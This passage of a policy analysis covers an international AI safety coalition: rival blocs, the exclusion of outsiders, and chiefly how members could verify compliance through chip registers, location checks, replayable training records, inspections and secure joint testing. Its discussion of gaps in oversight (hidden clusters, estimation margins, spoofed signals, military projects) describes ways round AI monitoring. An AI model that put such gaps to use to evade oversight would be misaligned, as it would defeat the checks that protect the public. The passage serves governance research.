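A founding group might provoke a rival group, making a worldwide agreement harder to reach. China has used the issue of exclusion to appeal to poorer countries. As the G7 discussed giving "trusted partners" access to American models, an official of China's main economic planning agency criticised "closed, exclusive and monopolistic approaches" to technology, The Next Web reports. In July 2026, governments signed the agreement establishing China's World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization,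 which requires little of its members and promises them access and development.

Governments are also forming more groups around AI supply chains. Pax Silica already had 24 signatories when nine governments signed another pact in November 2026. These groups could serve as the basis for a founding group, because their members control much of what outsiders need. But they could also weaken the main incentive to join it, because a government that can secure its chips through a supply pact that requires no AI safety law has less reason to join a second group that does.

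Whether two blocs stop each other from growing depends largely on whether a state can belong to both. Suppose the founders hold half of the AI economy, a rival bloc holds three tenths, and full access is again worth 6. Complying with the founders' standard costs a state 2, while the rival bloc requires nothing.

| Choice | Value to the state |
|---|---|
| Founders only | 6 × 0.5 − 2 = 1.0 |
| Rival bloc only | 6 × 0.3 = 1.8 |
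| Both | 6 × 0.8 − 2 = 2.8 |

If the state has to choose between the two blocs, it picks the rival and does not regulate. If it can join both, it adopts the founders' standard and keeps its other trade. An automatic ban on trade with uncertified states would force the choice, so the founders could lose members even though the ban was meant to keep them. They could avoid this by banning only the riskiest trade, such as large exports of advanced chips, and not penalizing states for belonging to China's organization.

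European trade history shows that a rival group need not last. In 1960, Britain and six other countries that had stayed out of the European Economic Community founded the European Free Trade Association. Britain and Denmark left for the larger group in 1973, and Portugal, Austria and Sweden followed later. But Comecon, the Soviet bloc's trade organization, lasted for more than forty years without merging with another group, until the Soviet system collapsed.

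China's organization has a superpower behind it, as Comecon did, so a merger on the founders' terms is unlikely. But Comecon's economies were largely closed to the West, whereas many countries already use both American cloud services and Chinese open-weight models. These countries have a strong interest in preventing a complete split and may press both blocs to recognise each other's tests. The blocs could start narrowly, with a shared method for checking whether a model helps users make biological weapons.

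### Rules that others wrote

Outsiders have reason to object even if no rival bloc forms. Ryan observes that developing countries appear only once in Amodei's essay, as recipients of benefits that the coalition might choose to share. Many have weak defences against cyberattacks and hospitals that an epidemic could quickly overwhelm. They would bear some of the worst consequences of an accident but have no say in the rules meant to prevent it. Ryan adds that exclusion is especially awkward for democracies, because they base their claim to write rules for others on letting people take part.

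States sometimes accept rules they had no vote on. Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein follow most EU single-market law and contribute money to poorer EU regions in exchange for access to the market, although none of them votes in the EU. Norwegians have long complained about the arrangement, but they rejected full membership, which would have given them a vote, in two referendums. States outside a closed AI coalition would not have the option of joining.

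Open admission would give states outside the founding group a say in the standard, because any state that met the published criteria would become a full member. Norland would still have to comply with a standard it had not written, but as a member it could help to change that standard. A two-thirds rule could keep new members from quickly weakening the standard, as in the example with 31 states.

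A vote held only after the main decisions have been made may not satisfy everyone. The founders could let prospective members comment on the draft and require a full review once membership had doubled. Ryan would go further and give the states most exposed to biological and cyber risks a central role in setting testing and reporting standards. That would slow the negotiations, but it could also improve the standards. For example, officials who run a small hospital system are more likely to notice that a reporting deadline requires staff they do not have.

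Many states could not meet the criteria without help, so open admission would mean little to them unless the founders offered aid. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) proposes a single framework with annexes that would link rules on AI to equitable access, technical capability and participation across regions. The framework would also create a shared scientific capacity and a common way of evaluating frontier models. A founding group could likewise link its rules to aid by paying to train regulators and giving candidate members supervised computing time. The record of environmental treaties suggests that such offers attract members.

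Aid helps states that want to comply but cannot afford to. It does much less for China, which has the money and the engineers, and objects that others are trying to hold it back. China would care more about whether the founders would certify it if it met the standard. A US-led group would find that hard to promise, because the US restricts China's access to advanced chips for military reasons that better AI safety laws would not remove. The founders could certify China and open their markets to its AI products while still refusing it the most advanced chips. China might consider that too little, but it would be a real offer, and other governments could see whether China had turned it down.

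## Could members tell whether the others comply?

Founders could offer certification to China or any other state only if they could check whether it met the standard. They would also need to be able to check one another. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that governments may refuse to regulate their own companies unless they can see their rivals doing the same.

A state can fall short by not passing the required law, by not enforcing it, or by failing to notice when its developers break it. There is much better evidence about whether states have passed the law than about whether developers follow it.

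| What to check | Evidence | Who could collect it | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| The state has passed the law | Published statutes and regulations | Anyone who can read them | High, unless important rules are secret |
| The regulator enforces it | Staff, budget, inspection files, refused licences, fines | Auditors from an international body or other members | Moderate, because the regulator writes most of the records |
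| Developers obey it | Training records, test results, chip and power data, reports from staff | Regulators, outside testers, inspectors, intelligence agencies | Low today for large training runs |

### Laws and regulators

Checking the law takes little time. Schwab and colleagues searched the official texts of twenty jurisdictions in less than eight weeks. The main difficulty is that a statute may leave the important details to technical rules that outsiders can't see, like the unpublished White House framework for testing models. Certifiers could refuse to count any rule that a state kept secret.

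Enforcement is harder to judge. If a regulator has never fined anyone, its companies may be complying, or it may not be checking. Auditors could choose a few licensed models at random, read their files and have another country's institute repeat some of the tests. If a model failed, that would cast doubt on the regulator's other licences. These audits would help to catch compliance that exists only on paper, as when Japanese banks met their capital ratios after their government changed the accounting rules.

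Governments mostly rely on what AI developers tell them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed the European, American and British approaches and found that none had an independent technical way to confirm a company's compute figures or to confirm that the company had disclosed all its relevant training runs.

### Accounting for the chips

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, break the problem down into four claims that a state would have to prove:

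- Its developers trained and used their declared models in the way they reported.
- Those models have the properties the rules require.
- Its known data centres did no other large-scale AI work.
- It has no hidden data centres.

A cheat would attack whichever claim was easiest to fake, so the whole system is only about as strong as its weakest check.

The method is like checking a taxi driver's list of journeys against the car's odometer. Norland's 5,000 chips can perform about 5.2 × 10²⁴ operations in 30 days. Training the developer's planned model would take 3 × 10²⁴ operations, or about 17 days. The data centre would have to account for the other 13 days, perhaps by showing that it rented the chips to a weather service or left them idle.

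Ansari rated 20 ways of monitoring or controlling chips by how close they are to use. These are the most relevant for checking a training run:

| Method | What it can reveal | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud billing records | Who used how many chips, and for how long | Works today | Misses companies that own their chips |
| Power meters | Roughly how much work a data centre does | Works today for rough estimates | Cannot tell AI training from other heavy computing |
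| Site inspections | Which chips are there and how they connect | Works today | Labour-intensive and not continuous |
| Chip register | Who holds each chip | Near-term | Governments must first find the chips already sold |
| Timed location checks | Roughly where a chip is | Near-term | A well-equipped cheat might fake the signal |
| Tamper-resistant counters in chips | How many operations a chip has performed | Research | No working prototype |
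| Replayable training records | Whether a declared run happened as described | Research | Nobody has developed a secure and efficient version |

A location check works by sending a chip a coded message and timing the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip whose reply arrives within 10 milliseconds can be at most 1,500 kilometres from the server that sent the message. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers could run these checks for less than $1 million over several years.

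Software can also recognise AI training from a data centre's power use and network traffic. In one test it was 95 percent accurate across ten types of model. However, nobody has systematically tested it against an operator who disguises the training.

Replayable records would give much more detail. The developer saves copies of the model at intervals during training and records which data it used in between. An inspector picks some intervals at random, repeats the training in each from the saved copy at its start, and checks that the result matches the copy at its end. If the developer had falsified a tenth of the intervals, replaying 20 chosen at random would expose the fraud 88 percent of the time, but only 18 percent of the time if it had falsified one in a hundred. Even an honest developer's replays can differ slightly from the original training, so inspectors would have to allow a margin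 of error that a cheat could exploit.

#### How long would the better methods take?

Counters inside chips would be the slowest way to check compliance. Nvidia's H100 already counts its operations, but Nvidia designed the counters to find faults, and owners may be able to tamper with them. Ansari cites an estimate that developing secure versions would take 18 months to four years, and getting enough of the new chips into use would take another four years. A programme that began now would finish between 2032 and 2034. By then, Ansari warns, chip production may have spread to more countries, and the founders would have lost the control over supply they need to enforce such a requirement.

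Harack, Trager and colleagues are more hopeful about separate devices attached to a data centre's network (*Verification for International AI Governance*, 2025). They think focused work might produce these within months. Rival governments could also build the devices together in older factories, whereas nobody can fully check a finished advanced chip without destroying it. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) outlines a design for such a device, which would record the traffic entering and leaving a cluster of chips. The device would not help anyone find a cluster that a state had hidden.

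Harack and colleagues conclude that states cannot verify compliance with rules on data-centre computing today, though they expect this to be possible after five years of serious effort. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) concludes that verifying many agreements is likely feasible even if governments need it very soon, but it assumes substantial political will and some help from the states under inspection. The disagreement is partly about access. A state that lets inspectors live beside its data centres can prove a good deal about its compliance now, while one that accepts only remote monitoring will have to wait for the technology to be developed.

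#### Inspectors on site

In a draft agreement from MIRI, the non-profit that wants to halt progress towards superintelligence, Scher and colleagues propose intrusive checks. Every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility. Governments would have to submit a register of these clusters within 120 days, update it at least every 90 days, and give two weeks' notice before moving chips. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would have to give written approval for each training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. If the inspectors could not tell what a set of chips was doing, its operator would have to switch it off.

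Hidden chips are the harder part of checking compliance. Scher and colleagues think a data centre with 100,000 H100s would be hard to hide and that intelligence agencies could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect clusters of fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. An unlicensed data centre just over Trager and colleagues' 1,000-chip limit might therefore go unnoticed for the month it would need to reach 10²⁴ FLOP.

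People may be the best source of evidence about such places. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes and staff interviews simple enough to start soon, though their success depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. MIRI's draft would offer whistleblowers and their families asylum. It would also allow up to 20 short-notice inspections a year in each country, with access within 24 hours.

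But these inspections would need the agreement of the whole Executive Council, which at first would consist of the United States and China. Either could therefore block an inspection of its own sites. The Chemical Weapons Convention, on which Scher and colleagues modelled the provision, has the better rule that an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of its council votes to stop it.

### Would members' tests agree?

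Even a perfect record of how a developer trained a model does not show whether the model is dangerous. Arms inspectors can often measure what they are looking for. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes two Soviet missiles that looked the same from outside, only one of which was banned by treaty. Inspectors could tell them apart by the radiation from their warheads. No instrument can measure a model's danger in this way, so regulators have to rely on tests whose results depend on who runs them.

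Suppose the standard forbids the release of any model that can complete more than half of a set of hacking tasks. The same model could be legal in one member state and illegal in another because their regulators tested it differently. It might complete 40 percent of the tasks when one regulator gives it basic instructions, and 60 percent when another writes better instructions and allows several attempts.

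A network of government AI institutes is working on this problem. It started in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. Its members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States, but not China.

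UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, from February 2026, lists eight points on which members agree. For example, they agree that testers should state what a test is for before they run it and describe their methods well enough for others to repeat them. Members had not settled how much to publish, since publishing a detailed test of whether a model can help build a weapon might help someone build one.

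The network finished its first joint guidance in July 2026. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) advises outside testers on tests that software can grade. Testers should score every model the same way. They may adapt their instructions to each model to find out the most it can do, as long as they record every change. The two regulators in the example could then at least see why their results differed.

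The guidance leaves out attempts to break a model's safeguards, most issues specific to AI agents, and tests of how a model is inclined to behave. The incidents of 2026 exposed problems in these areas. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that members will focus on agents next.

The network's documents describe shared methods but no powers to inspect another country's developers. CAISI (2026), the American institute, says it will keep advocating for US interests in the network. A founding group could adopt the network's methods, but it would need a separate body to decide whether a member had complied.

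### How much cheating can the standard tolerate?

A duty to report incidents can be useful even if some companies cheat. If they hide one incident in ten, regulators still learn from the other nine. Penalties can also make up for patchy inspection. If skipping a required test saves a company 2 million euros but getting caught would cost it 100 million, it has no financial reason to cheat once the chance of detection exceeds 2 percent.

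An undetected violation matters much more under a cap on capabilities, because one hidden training run could produce the model that the cap was meant to prevent. The developer might also gain a lead that a fine could not reverse.

Suppose inspectors can estimate a data centre's computing to within 5 percent. Norland has 5,000 chips in total, so inspectors there could miss the work of 250, which would need almost four months to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. At a site with 100,000 chips, they could miss the work of 5,000, which would need only six days. Estimates this accurate might be good enough to check compliance with a cap in Norland but not in the countries with the leading developers.

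Detecting violations also gets harder over time. As training methods improve, inspectors would have to look for smaller training runs each year, about a third the size of the previous year's. Scher and colleagues therefore want to restrict research into better training methods as well. A founding group that required only testing and reporting could avoid that restriction and accept that its inspectors would miss some small violations.

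### Inspection without espionage

An inspector with full access to a data centre can steal its secrets, the most valuable of which include the model's weights, the methods used to train it and any military data it has processed. Trager and colleagues would leave inspections to national regulators. This protects trade secrets, but members then have to trust each other's regulators, which is difficult between rivals.

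Harack and colleagues propose a way to check a rival's claims without seeing its data. Suppose the United States wants to check a Chinese training run:

1. During training, equipment that both governments have inspected turns the developer's data into short codes and sends them to the American side. The codes do not reveal the data, but any later change to the data would produce a different code.
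2. The developer sends an encrypted copy of the data to a neutral data centre that the two governments built and guard together.
3. Computers there confirm that the data match the codes, then run tests that the American side has kept secret so that the developer could not prepare for them.
4. Only the results leave the building.

*AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) argues that tools of this kind could make AI governance credible without exposing state or company secrets. The tools would need far better security than the industry has now. Harack and colleagues note that experts do not believe any civilian AI data centre could withstand a serious attack by a capable state. A neutral data centre that held several countries' best models would be an especially tempting target.

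Simpler precautions could start sooner. Seals and cameras can expose tampering with equipment without recording what the chips compute. Power meters can report averages, because a spy could extract data from a thousand readings a second but not from a daily total. Ansari argues for making tampering visible, as nuclear inspections do, because no equipment can be completely tamper-proof.

### Projects outside the civilian rules

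The scheme proposed by Trager and colleagues covers only civilian AI, so a member state could report every civilian training run truthfully while its defence ministry trained a more powerful model. If chips went missing, other members might suspect that the ministry had them, but civilian inspectors would have no right to ask the ministry about them.

AI-enabled weapons are harder to check than military data centres. Harack and colleagues rate rules on these weapons as only slightly verifiable today and still of limited verifiability after five years of work, because weapons move around and armed forces will not open them to rivals. A military data centre stays in one place and needs the same chips as a civilian one. MIRI's draft would cover military data centres but allow more automated monitoring and fewer foreign visitors there. Scher and colleagues admit that other members may consider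 this unfair.

Members could also count military chips without asking what the chips are used for. If a register showed that Norland's ministry had received 3,000 chips, other governments would know that it could train a 10²⁴ FLOP model in about ten days. They would not know whether it had done so, but they could ask for an explanation or stop selling it chips.

Inspectors could learn a little more from the cables that connect the chips. Training a large model requires much faster connections between chips than running one, so an army with slow connections could use existing models but would struggle to train new ones. Better methods of training across distant sites are weakening this limit. Ansari reports that start-ups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters over ordinary internet connections.

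Progress on military verification would also give the founders more to offer China, because the United States limits chip sales there mainly for military reasons. Baker and colleagues suggest that narrower controls might replace restrictions on whole countries if exporters could verify how buyers used their chips.

### States without a capable regulator

The MIRI Technical Governance Team says monitoring costs are hardest on small states, which have smaller economies and less intelligence capacity. It recommends that richer members provide technical assistance and share the costs. It also expects the founders to do much of the monitoring early on, when there are more outsiders to watch and fewer members to share the expense.

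Small states usually have less to monitor, too. Norland has one ambitious developer and one large data centre, so it needs a few specialists rather than a large agency. It could also save effort by choosing tests carefully. The French institute, in advice summarised by UK AISI, recommends first deciding which results would change a regulator's decision, then starting with light tests and going deeper only if they reveal a possible problem.

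Norland might still be unable to hire those specialists, because AI companies can pay them more. Under Trager and colleagues' plan, Norland could ask the International AI Organization to monitor the developer. The organization would probably produce better evidence than an understaffed national office, and other members might trust it more.

It would also create a conflict of interest, because the organization would be certifying a state partly on the basis of its own work and could be reluctant to admit that its staff had missed something. Another member's regulator could audit those cases instead. Norland would still need some staff of its own. Its government would have to decide whether to fine the developer or stop a training run, and a minister who could not understand the organization's findings might do nothing.
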